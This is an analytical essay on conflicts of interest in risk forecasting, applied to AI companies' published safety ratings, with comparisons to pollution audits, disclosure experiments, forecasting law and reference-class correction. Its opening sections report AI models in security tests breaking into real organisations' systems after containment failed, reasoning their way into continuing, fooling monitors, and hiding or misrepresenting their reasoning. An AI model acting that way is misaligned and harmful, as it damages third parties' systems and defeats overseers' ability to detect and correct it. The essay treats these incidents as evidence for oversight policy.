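In 2026, several companies' models entered real organisations' computer systems during security tests. OpenAI disclosed the first case in July, which led Anthropic to review more than 141,000 of its test runs, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic found three incidents, and in August it found a fourth from January. In each case, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in a testing partner's set-up had left the model connected. Meta confirmed a similar incident in August, CNN reported. In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems, according to *The Indian Express*.

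Anthropic had come close to predicting this kind of accident in its April report, where it wrote that its sealed test environments might sometimes be misconfigured in a way that let a capable model escape. It also admitted to errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security, but judged that these did not pose significant safety risks for a model of that ability. The January incident had already happened when Anthropic published that judgement, but nobody had noticed it.

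The incidents did not strictly disprove the "very low" rating, which was about actions that could contribute to a much larger disaster. The prediction about monitors also technically held, because it covered models working inside the company and the incidents happened in an outside partner's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledged that the company's earlier safety work had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Its assessment had left out the setting where the incidents occurred, much as a toll-road forecast might leave out a competing free road.

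Meta's and Google's earlier documents were less specific. Meta's February 2025 framework focused on people using AI for cyberattacks or for chemical and biological weapons. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework also covered models that might resist human control. Both listed capabilities that would trigger precautions, but neither gave a probability that a model would leave its test environment. Anthropic looks worse than the other two partly because it published more that people could check.

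The incidents led Anthropic to raise its risk rating. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) called the risk from Anthropic's models in the summer of 2025 "very low, but not fully negligible", and the company used almost the same words for Claude Opus 4.6. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of a system card from "low" to "very low" to match the rest of the document. In August it moved the rating to "low", citing the incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic later said the new rating reflected its increased uncertainty.

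The August report also revealed a gap in one of the company's safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. The gap went unnoticed for eleven months and led Anthropic to revise that risk rating too, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the document. Anthropic made each revision after discovering a failure, so the ratings served more to record problems than to forecast them.

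Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had believed they were in a simulation. In September Anthropic withdrew that reading. It now thought that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had been reckless in pursuing their task. It also said that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

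Anthropic's first account was more flattering than its correction, which is consistent with an interest in playing down risk. But the company blamed its haste to disclose for the error, and it published the correction a few weeks before offering shares to the public. It also arranged for METR to investigate with wide access to its records and staff. A company mainly concerned with protecting the share sale could have kept quiet.

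### Employees' doubts about the strongest models

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) comes closest to showing how private views inside the companies compare with their published ones. The article, published on 24 November, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models, which had proved difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Researchers and employees also feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

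OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and that it might slow down or hold back even when this cost it money. It said it had already delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. In the responses that Mills quotes, neither company denied the employees' account or estimated the risk.

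Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story, but they can't show what share of the companies' employees agree, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter. But many employees own shares and would profit from a release, so they had a financial reason to stay quiet. Saying that a model is too powerful to release may make its maker look good, but the sources also said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave misleading accounts of it, which would worry customers.

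The article does not prove that Anthropic's published ratings were insincere. The company's August rating of "low" covered earlier models, and the company had already said that it would not release the stronger of two internal models. If the newest models caused the employees' doubts, the rating may have been honest in August and out of date by November. An outdated rating affects readers who rely on it in much the same way as an insincere one.

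### Scoring a forecast of something that has not happened

Forecasts of rare catastrophes can't build up a track record, and nobody would be left to score a forecast of human extinction that came true. Suppose one forecaster gives a 25% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and another gives 0.4%. They therefore give 75% and 99.6% chances that no catastrophe happens. If none does, that outcome would favour the second forecaster by only about 1.3 to 1, even after decades of waiting.

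Testing has a similar limit, because it can show that a behaviour is uncommon without showing that it will be uncommon enough once a model is widely used. When something never happens in n independent trials, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3 ÷ n. If Anthropic had found no incidents in its 141,000 test runs, the true rate could still have been about one in 47,000. At that rate, a model that carried out a million similar tasks a day would misbehave about 21 times a day.

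Near-misses help in estimating the risk of a catastrophe because a catastrophe usually requires several things to go wrong, and some of those failures happen often enough to be counted. Suppose a disaster requires a model to attempt something harmful (a 10% chance), containment to fail (10%), people to notice too late (10%) and the damage to become irreversible (1%). If each probability is conditional on the earlier steps, the overall risk is one in 100,000. If near-misses then show that containment and detection each fail half the time, the risk becomes one in 4,000, which is 25 times as high but might still be called "very low".

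The 2026 incidents showed how these middle steps can fail. Containment failed, and Anthropic did not notice until it checked months later. The failures were also connected. Anthropic tested a newer set of monitors on the records and found that they would have missed the most serious incident, because the model's own reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was happening. An assessment that treated the model's misjudgement and the monitor's failure as independent would have underestimated the risk, much as rating agencies did when they assumed that too few of a CDO's loans would default together.

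The incidents provide less evidence about whether a model would pursue a harmful goal of its own. Anthropic found that its models stuck to their assigned exercise, did not coordinate with one another and did not hide what they had done. In a simulation of the worst incident, the model responsible for it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models' result may not carry over to real systems, because they acted only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

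In its April report, Anthropic gave another reason to expect warnings before a disaster. If a model has many opportunities to attack and the same small chance of taking each one, the probability that it attacks exactly once is never more than about 37%. It is more likely to attack either never or more than once, and repeated attacks give monitors more than one chance to notice. This argument works only if someone is monitoring the model, and Anthropic learned of its four incidents, which involved seven separate test runs, only through later searches.

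The number of near-misses a company reports also depends on how thoroughly it searches for them. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious, which is reassuring, but a company that scanned no records could also report no incidents.

### Who pays independent risk forecasters

Independent forecasters also have funders, many of whom are worried about AI. One of the largest is Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025), which gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. It has funded both the Forecasting Research Institute and Epoch AI. A forecaster who concluded that the danger from AI was negligible would weaken the case for further grants, just as a security company would lose business if cybercrime turned out to do little financial damage.

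This pressure has not prevented low estimates. In the institute's 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. In 2023 Open Philanthropy awarded prizes for essays that might change its views on AI, and most of the winners argued for less concern. But a single prize payment can't support an organisation for years as grants can. People who already fear AI are also more likely to make a career of studying its risks, so estimates in the field could be skewed high even if no funder objected to low ones.

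These funders also have ties to Anthropic. Moskovitz was an early investor in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works there and co-wrote its 2025 pilot report. Such ties could encourage leniency towards the company as easily as alarm about the whole industry.

Surveys that compare industry staff with other experts give mixed results. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, about 60% of AI experts at universities had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with about 40% of those at private companies. Company staff may be more confident because they know more about their employers' precautions, or because they are reluctant to think badly of their employers. The Forecasting Research Institute published the first results from its expert panel in November 2025 and found no systematic differences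 between the forecasts of industry staff, computer scientists, economists and policy specialists. The panel's questions were mostly about AI's progress and its effects on society, so the results don't show whether industry staff underestimate the chance of a catastrophe.

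## Changing who chooses, pays and checks the forecaster

Changing who pays the forecaster doesn't fully remove conflicts of interest. An evaluator that needs a company's goodwill has a reason to please it even without taking a fee, and investors who pay for bond ratings have interests of their own. The 2003 Settlement separated share analysts from bankers but left both working for the same firms. A more thorough reform takes the choice of forecaster away from everyone with a stake in the answer. The best evidence on this comes from an experiment with pollution audits, although the auditors were measuring pollution rather than forecasting it.

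### Factory auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit of their air and water pollution. The factory chose and paid the auditor. Under the rules, a factory could use the same audit firm for at most three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certification for a false report. But factories paid only about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory, cost about 40,000, so auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements.

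Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system. They chose about half of 473 factories at random and changed four things for them over two years:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
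- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on surprise visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these checks. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other factories kept hiring their own auditors, and near the end of the experiment the colleges checked a sample of these auditors' readings too. The auditors reported about 85% of readings as within the legal limit, but the checks found that only 56% were. For particles in boiler smoke, the auditors put 73% of the factories between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, while the checks put 19% there. Real pollution readings don't cluster so tightly just below the limit, so the auditors were evidently inventing many of the figures.

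Under the new system, the gap between the auditors' reports and the checks fell from 29 percentage points to about 5. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. This is unusually good evidence that the payment arrangement itself causes bias, because the researchers assigned it at random. In studies of share analysts, by contrast, optimists may choose certain employers.

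About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system than at the others. A few extreme readings at the other factories account for much of this difference, and capping the top 1% of readings cuts it to 0.11. The improvement was mostly in water pollution, and nearly all of it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be chance.

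The dirtiest plants responded most because accurate reports were more likely to bring them a serious penalty. When the regulator's inspectors found pollution slightly above the limit, the regulator threatened to close the factory or cut off its power in less than 10% of cases. When they found pollution above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%.

Duflo and colleagues could not separate the effects of the four changes. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but this is only a before-and-after comparison. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. If nobody checked their work, auditors could take a higher fee without auditing any better. If their work was checked but factories still hired them, they would still want a reputation for leniency. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the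 checkers might start colluding with the auditors.

### Could AI evaluators work this way?

In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired its own auditor. In 2010 the US Senate voted to change a similar arrangement in credit ratings by having a board assign agencies to rate new structured securities such as CDOs, but the final law only required the SEC to study the idea.

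Randomly assigning forecasters should help even when every forecaster is honest. A wind developer, for example, could no longer get three forecasts and show the bank only the highest.

For AI, a public body could keep a list of qualified evaluators, assign one to each company and pay the evaluators from a levy on all the companies. The levy would be the easy part, since New York's new AI safety law already charges the largest developers to fund the office that will administer it. That money pays for officials, though, not outside evaluators.

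Access is a harder problem, because a central fund would not have made METR independent of Anthropic, which controlled what METR could see and publish. In Gujarat, a factory that failed to submit an audit could lose its water and electricity. An AI evaluator would need a similar legal right of access, and someone other than the company would have to decide what the published report leaves out.

Perhaps a handful of organisations could do what METR did at Anthropic, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. This matters less than it seems, because even if only one organisation were qualified and there were nothing to randomise, the AI company still could not dismiss it or cut its pay. Evaluators also need time to learn how an AI company works, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in such cases.

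With so few evaluators, ranking them by accuracy would mostly measure luck. Checking individual tests would work better. Suppose an evaluator runs 200 safety tests on a model and wrongly passes 20 of them. If a second team repeats 40 of the tests, chosen at random, there is about a 99% chance that those 40 include at least one of the mistakes.

Checks like these work only when a second team can repeat the measurement. A second team can rerun a test of whether a model can break into a computer system, but it can't measure the chance of a catastrophe by 2030. The Gujarat system is therefore better suited to checking the evidence behind a risk forecast than the forecast itself.

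### Disclosing who pays

Disclosing a conflict of interest to readers is much easier than removing it. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah note in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on conflicts includes disclosure. Disclosure should work by letting readers discount what they read, as the client does in Crawford and Sobel's model, but that model assumes that clients discount by the right amount.

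Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, used jars of coins to test the effect of disclosing an adviser's incentives. Estimators saw a jar briefly from a distance and estimated its value with help from an adviser who could study it up close. Advisers who earned more when the estimate was accurate suggested roughly $16 on average. Those who earned more when the estimate was high suggested about $20 if their incentive was not disclosed to the estimator, and about $24 if it was. Estimators discounted the advice more heavily after disclosure, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration.

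Cain and colleagues give two reasons for the exaggeration. Advisers expected the other person to discount their advice, so they exaggerated to compensate, and they felt freer to mislead once they had warned the person. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), by the same three researchers, reports further experiments on both mechanisms. The researchers also found that people discounted biased advice more when they saw it beside unbiased advice.

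Later experiments have produced conflicting evidence about how far this applies outside the laboratory. *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, by Deck and Tracy, again used jars of coins and gave advisers a reputation to protect. It concluded that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Other researchers found that disclosure helps if advisers face feedback or sanctions. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, by Cain and Banker (2020), replies that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. Cain co-wrote the original study and is not a neutral judge of its critics, but the objection is a good one for forecasts, because a sincere optimist isn't lying and will show no signs of dishonesty.

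Disclosure may mainly help experts, since only large investors corrected for the bias in underwriters' recommendations, but without it no one can make that correction. If Epoch AI had disclosed OpenAI's role in FrontierMath from the start, readers could have judged OpenAI's score more cautiously. When AI companies and their evaluators publish a result, they should at least disclose who paid, who could edit the report and what they withheld. They could also print an independent forecast beside the company's own, which is closer to the remedy that worked in the laboratory.

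### Suing over a forecast

Investors who lose money can sometimes sue the forecaster, which makes deliberate shading more expensive. But since 1995, a "safe harbour" in American law has protected many listed companies' forecasts from these lawsuits if the forecast comes with meaningful warnings, or if the investors can't prove that the company knew it was false.

The safe harbour does not cover initial public offerings, and companies going public rarely publish projections. The legal website JD Supra attributes this to the lack of protection.

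Companies found another route through blank-cheque companies, or SPACs, which are shells that raise money from investors and then merge with a private business. The merger gives the business a stock market listing without an ordinary share sale. Many people assumed that the safe harbour covered these mergers, and projections became common. Blankespoor and colleagues found in 2022 that only about a third of the merged companies met their revenue forecasts.

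In January 2024 the SEC made the safe harbour unavailable to blank-cheque companies. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2024), the aim was to treat their forecasts like those in traditional share sales. The SEC also required companies to disclose the main assumptions behind their projections. The market for blank-cheque mergers had already collapsed by then, so it is hard to tell whether the rule made forecasts more cautious or only rarer. Forecasts are rare in traditional share sales, which suggests they would become rarer in these mergers too. Investors would then lose the careful projections along with the inflated ones.

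Anthropic's share offering falls under the same exclusion. This may be one reason its filing lists many dangers without a probability or a date, while its chief executive gives both in public. The safe harbour could protect forecasts Anthropic makes after its shares are listed.

Australian law is tougher on forecasters. A forecast counts as misleading if its maker had no reasonable grounds for it, and in many cases the maker must produce evidence of them. Brisbane's Clem7 toll tunnel opened in 2010, and its operator collapsed the next year after traffic fell far short of the forecast in the prospectus. In 2015 AECOM, the engineering firm that made that forecast, agreed to pay about US$201 million to settle claims by investors and the operator's receivers. Forecasters also faced lawsuits over Sydney's Lane Cove Tunnel and Brisbane's Airport Link.

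The Clem7 settlement left no ruling on whether the forecast was dishonest, careless or unlucky. That uncertainty also affects honest consultants, who could be held liable for bad luck. Suppose a consultant earns A$2 million for a sound traffic forecast that still has a one-in-ten chance of being far too high. If one in ten of those misses leads to a judgment of A$300 million, the expected cost is A$3 million, which is more than the fee. The consultant would have to charge more, lower the forecast or refuse the work, perhaps leaving it to firms with too little money to be worth suing.

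Liability could have a worse effect on risk forecasts. An AI company that puts the chance of a disaster at 5% gives future plaintiffs evidence that it knew of the risk, so its lawyers would probably prefer that nobody wrote the number down. A sensible rule would punish companies for publishing estimates that contradict their internal ones or have no basis, but protect honest estimates that turn out wrong. Companies would still have a reason to stay silent unless the law also required them to publish an estimate.

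### What the law requires AI companies to say

No American state asks for such an estimate. The closest thing to a required forecast is in a European code that companies can decline to sign.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Must the company estimate when more dangerous models will arrive? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, but supports binding law | Yes | The EU's AI Office |
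| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No | State officials |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | No | State officials |
| Illinois' SB 315 | In force from January 2027, audits from January 2028 | No | State officials and an auditor that the company hires |

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. Companies that sign its safety chapter divide dangerous capabilities into risk tiers. They must estimate when they will have a model beyond the highest tier that any of their models has reached. They can give this estimate as a range of dates or as probabilities, and they must explain their assumptions. A template that METR published to help companies comply has a section headed "Estimated timelines to higher tiers".

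This is a real capability forecast, and it can turn out to be wrong. But each company defines its own tiers, and a distant date suits the company because it postpones the precautions that the next tier requires. The company sends the full document to the AI Office and may publish only a summary, so the public might never see the dates.

CSET explains that the code is a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. The Act is binding, and in August 2026 the Commission gained the power to fine makers of general-purpose models. Most leading American developers signed at least the code's safety chapter, but Meta refused.

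California and New York require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In New York, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) applies this duty to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train very large models. They must assess the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than fifty people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. They must also send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The law does not require them to give probabilities or dates.

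New York also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those a company made reasonably and in good faith. This comes close to a ban on strategic misrepresentation. A rating such as "very low" would be hard to prove false, but much easier if the company's internal estimate was 10%. Companies that redact a document must keep the full version for five years, so investigators could later compare what a company knew with what it published.

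The penalties are small. New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Lawmakers cut these limits from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, which puts California's limit at $1 million per violation. For a company that barely qualifies, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for Anthropic or OpenAI it is a far smaller share. Gujarat's worst polluters cleaned up because they could lose their electricity, and these fines give an AI company a much weaker reason to change its behaviour.

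California's is the only one of the three state laws with a record so far. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking it by releasing a coding model without safeguards that the company's own framework seemed to require. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and admitted that the wording was unclear. A company that writes its own commitments can word them loosely enough to dispute whether it has broken them.

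### Auditors that the audited company hires

New York's bill originally required large developers to hire outside auditors, but lawmakers removed that requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois kept a similar requirement. Its law, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, is the first in the country to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers, starting in January 2028, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

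The law firm Cooley, in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), describes this as a move from documenting safety processes to demonstrating that they work. That improves on self-reporting, but the developer hires the auditor, the same arrangement that produced false reports on Gujarat's factories. According to LegiScan's summary, the Illinois law sets rules on auditors' access and the publication of results, so a lenient auditor would at least risk public embarrassment. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation matters more in a market with few auditors, but add that American experience shows reputation is not enough.

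The audit also checks only whether companies comply "with their own standards", as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights puts it in *Show Your Work* (2026). An auditor could truthfully report that a company followed every step of its framework without judging whether its risk rating was right. Anthropic's 2026 security incidents happened in a partner's tests, which its risk assessment had left out. An audit limited to the company's own framework could easily have missed them too.

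Cooley cites as a precedent the EU's Digital Services Act, which makes the largest online platforms pay for yearly audits. The law bars fees that depend on the result and limits how long a platform can keep the same auditor. These rules prevent the crudest pressure on auditors, but the platform still chooses its auditor and can replace it the next year.

Congress may replace the state laws before any Illinois audit takes place. A bipartisan draft from June 2026 would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, and would freeze state laws on AI development for three years (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of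 state laws*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a different draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

Of these proposals, the power to block a release is the closest to Gujarat's power to cut off a factory's electricity. It would give companies a strong reason to take an honest audit seriously, but also a stronger reason to want a lenient auditor. Larger penalties therefore make it more important that someone other than the company chooses the auditor.

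## Correcting the numbers: past results, scored probabilities and published records

A bank may have no say in who prepares a developer's forecast, but it can adjust the forecast if it knows how similar ones turned out. The adjustment is the same whether the past errors came from optimism, bad models or deliberate distortion, so the bank doesn't have to determine why those forecasts were wrong.

### Forecasting from similar projects

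Reference class forecasting means predicting a project's result from the recorded results of similar ones. Kahneman and the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed the idea in the 1970s, and Flyvbjerg later turned it into a procedure for planners. The forecaster chooses a group of comparable finished projects, measures how widely their results varied, and decides where the new project belongs in that spread.

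Suppose a bank has records of ten earlier projects. Their output as a share of forecast was 0.40, 0.60, 0.65, 0.75, 0.80, 0.85, 0.85, 0.90, 1.00 and 1.20, an average of 0.80. A developer now forecasts 100 units for a new project, with an 80% range of 85 to 115. The bank multiplies 100 by 0.80 to get a central estimate of 80. Only four of the ten past projects produced between 85% and 115% of forecast, so the bank also widens the range. It drops the lowest and highest ratios and uses the remaining eight to set an 80% range of 60 to 100, which puts the developer's central estimate at the top of the bank's range.

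Even this range is too narrow, because the bank fitted and tested it on the same ten projects. If the new project resembles the old ones, the chance that it falls between the second-lowest and second-highest of ten is 7 in 11, or 64%. The bank would need the whole spread, from 40 to 120, to get a little above 80%. With 30 past projects the problem is smaller, since a range that covers the middle 24 should contain a new one about 74% of the time. In the UK government's *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* (2020), the consultancy Oxford Global Projects says 20 to 30 similar projects are enough.

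### Correcting the Norwegian oil forecasts

In *Debiasing probabilistic oil production forecasts*, Nesvold and Bratvold (2022) tried several corrections to the forecasts for 71 Norwegian oil fields that started producing between 1995 and 2020. After four years, almost 70% of the fields had produced less than the companies' central estimates.

The researchers built one forecast without using any geology. They took 19 abandoned fields, whose full production histories were known, and averaged how output rose and fell over time, giving more weight to fields close in size to the new one. They then scaled the result to the total oil the company expected to recover, and set the low and high estimates at 0.4 and 1.6 times the central one. A company that exaggerated the total would therefore still inflate this forecast.

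They also tested two rules for correcting the company's forecast. The first ignores the company's low and high estimates and multiplies its central estimate by three numbers to produce new low, central and high estimates. The second multiplies each of the company's three estimates by a separate number. Nesvold and Bratvold chose the multipliers so that production would match the corrected central estimate on average, with about a tenth of fields producing less than the low estimate and about a tenth producing more than the high one. The table applies their multipliers for the first four years to an imaginary field.

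| Estimate | Company's forecast | Corrected from the central estimate alone | Corrected from all three estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80 | 31 | 34 |
| Central | 100 | 79 | 79 |
| High | 120 | 113 | 119 |

Both rules cut the central estimate by about a fifth and the low estimate by more than half, but they hardly change the high estimate. The companies had judged fairly accurately how much a field might produce if things went well, but overestimated how much it might produce if things went badly.

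The researchers fitted the rules to nine-tenths of the fields and tested them on the rest, repeating this until every field had been tested. The corrected forecasts were about right on average, and about the right share of outcomes fell inside their ranges. The same was true of the forecast built from abandoned fields. *Debiasing Production Forecasts Through Reference Class Forecasting* (2020), a master's thesis from the same university, had found a similar improvement, with its corrections raising the share of outcomes inside the 80% range from 33% to 77%.

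Nesvold and Bratvold also scored each forecast with a rule that penalises both distance from the outcome and unnecessary width. On their scale, a perfect forecast gets 1 and the forecast from abandoned fields, which could be made without geologists, gets 0. The companies' original forecasts scored below zero throughout the first ten years. The two correction rules raised the score to just above zero. Using the companies' own low and high estimates made almost no difference, which suggests that these contained little information about which fields were riskier. Morgan Stanley's share analysts did better in this respect, since their wider ranges went with larger errors.

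The corrections worked less well on newer fields. When the researchers fitted them to fields that started by 2013 and tested them on later ones, the corrected forecasts were still too high because the companies had become more optimistic. A correction based on past errors will be too small whenever the errors are growing.

Equinor, the largest operator in Norway, paid for the study. This gives little reason to doubt the results, because they are unflattering to oil companies and Equinor would benefit from better forecasts. But the Norwegian authorities supplied the data on condition that the fields and companies stayed anonymous, so readers can't see how Equinor's forecasts compared with the others.

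### The British Treasury's uplifts

The British government has required a version of this method for large projects since 2003. HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)* tells officials to raise their estimates of cost and duration and lower their estimates of benefits, using the average errors in past forecasts by their own organisation or similar ones. Organisations without such records can use generic percentages. According to HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance*, these percentages come from a 2002 study by the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald.

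HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) shows how an uplift works. For an unusual civil engineering project expected to cost £100 million, the generic uplift is as much as 66%, which brings the total to £166 million. If the planners then spend £10 million to prevent a problem that would have cost £30 million, the uplift falls from £66 million to £36 million, and the total, including the £10 million, falls to £146 million. This rewards planners for looking for specific dangers, but it also lets them argue for a smaller uplift. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reference class forecasting*, a review of 61 papers, that there is no clear statistical basis for deciding how much a given precaution should reduce an uplift.

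The choice of percentage also matters. In Oxford Global Projects' data, the median overrun for 355 rail projects was 19%, but a fifth of them overran by more than 60%. For IT projects, the mean overrun was 42% even after the consultancy left out the most extreme cases, but the median was zero, so an uplift based on the median would add nothing to the budget. The Treasury also warns that a cost estimate which only one project in ten should exceed often fails to account for rare disasters.

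Park (2021) evaluated the policy in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*. The average overrun was 5% in 39 British transport projects that the government approved after 2003, compared with 38% in Mott MacDonald's earlier sample of 50 large public projects. The British budgets were meant to cover costs in 50% of cases and did so in 62%. In 68 American projects whose planners did not use the method, budgets were meant to cover costs in 70% of cases but did so in only 53%.

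These results are encouraging, but they don't show that the British became better at predicting costs. If projects cost 38% more than their budgets on average, adding 38% to every budget would remove the average overrun without anyone understanding costs any better. Individual British projects still ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over. The "before" figure comes from a different study that was not limited to transport. Park also had to leave out cancelled projects and cost increases from before the design was complete, when much of the increase usually occurs.

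A more realistic budget is still useful to a minister deciding whether to build something. The Department for Transport's *Rail infrastructure optimism bias covering note* reports that rail costs rose by only 7% on average once budgets included uplifts and contingencies. But uplifts help only if planners apply them correctly, and Lowe (2021), in *Green Book Roadshow Presentation*, lists failure to do so among the main findings of the Treasury's 2020 review.

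Results elsewhere for reference class forecasting are mostly but not always favourable. Cantarelli and colleagues cite a long case study of a large Danish public project in which the method did not improve the cost estimates. They also cite a study of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank, which found that the method would have prevented some projects that lost money but also blocked some worthwhile ones, and would not have improved the overall economic return.

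### Planners who expect the correction

Flyvbjerg and Kahneman disagreed about whether the method can overcome deliberate misstatement. Flyvbjerg wrote in 2006 that it had little potential where political and economic pressure mainly caused the errors. Kahneman told Park that it should reduce both honest and deliberate bias, as long as an independent body checked the figures. Park's results fit Kahneman's view better, though they can't show how much of the original bias was deliberate.

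Flyvbjerg's doubt is more justified once everyone knows the uplift. If officials add 40% to every estimate, a promoter who wants a final figure of £100 million can submit £71 million. Several studies in Cantarelli and colleagues' review warn of this. It is the same contest as in Crawford and Sobel's model. The uplift also penalises honest planners, because officials will raise a correct estimate of £140 million to £196 million.

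Officials can respond by basing the correction on each forecaster's own record. A consultant whose past estimates were accurate would get little or no uplift, while one who estimated £71 million for a project that cost £140 million would get a large uplift next time. This method requires years of results, and it fails if forecasters can escape a bad record by renaming their firm.

### Scoring honest probabilities

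A scoring rule gives forecasters a reason to be accurate. The best-known rule for probabilities is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950. It is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of a delay scores 0.49 if the delay happens and 0.09 if it doesn't.

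If the forecaster believes the chance is 30%, the expected score from saying so is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. Saying 10% or 50% instead raises it to 0.25. Under the Brier score, reporting a different probability from the one you believe adds the square of the difference to the expected score, here 0.20² = 0.04. Statisticians call a scoring rule "proper" when forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe.

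The forecaster may care about other things more than the score. Suppose a consultant's bonus falls by $1 million for each full point of Brier score, but every percentage point taken off the stated risk of delay brings in $1,000 of extra business. A consultant who believes the risk is 30% does best by reporting 25%, which costs $2,500 in expected bonus and earns $5,000. If the bonus falls by only $250,000 a point, the best report is 10%. A larger penalty reduces the understatement but never eliminates it, because a small enough understatement always costs less than it earns. Letting someone else assign and pay the forecaster, as in the Gujarat experiment, would eliminate it by removing the gain from the sale.

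The Brier score also does little to discourage forecasters from understating the risk of rare disasters. A forecaster who believes that the risk is 1% but reports 0.1% adds only 0.000081 to their expected score. If each point cost the forecaster $1 million, the understatement would cost $81 on average. A logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, penalizes such understatement much more heavily. But the extra penalty comes only if the disaster happens, and by then the forecaster may have been paid for years to reassure clients.

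### A forecast record for AI companies

At a minimum, each entry in an AI company's forecast record would have a deadline, a range, an outside judge and a probability for each outcome that the company or the public should worry about. The numbers in these two sample entries are invented.

| Part of the entry | Capability forecast | Risk forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Dated question | How long a software task will the company's best model complete half the time on 30 June 2027? | How many times will its models enter outside computer systems without permission during 2027? |
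| Low, central and high estimates | 30, 60 and 120 hours | 0, 1 and 4 times |
| Named downsides | 5% chance of no improvement (worse for investors); 10% chance that it passes a danger threshold before safeguards are ready (worse for the public) | 2% chance that an incident causes more than $10 million of damage |
| Judge | An outside evaluator with access to the model | An outside investigator with access to the company's logs |

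The company would then publish the result of every question, including the ones it got wrong. It could not withdraw a question that had become awkward or irrelevant, as OpenAI in effect did when it dropped its persuasion rating. If a forecast would reveal secrets to competitors, the company could file it with a regulator and publish it after the deadline.

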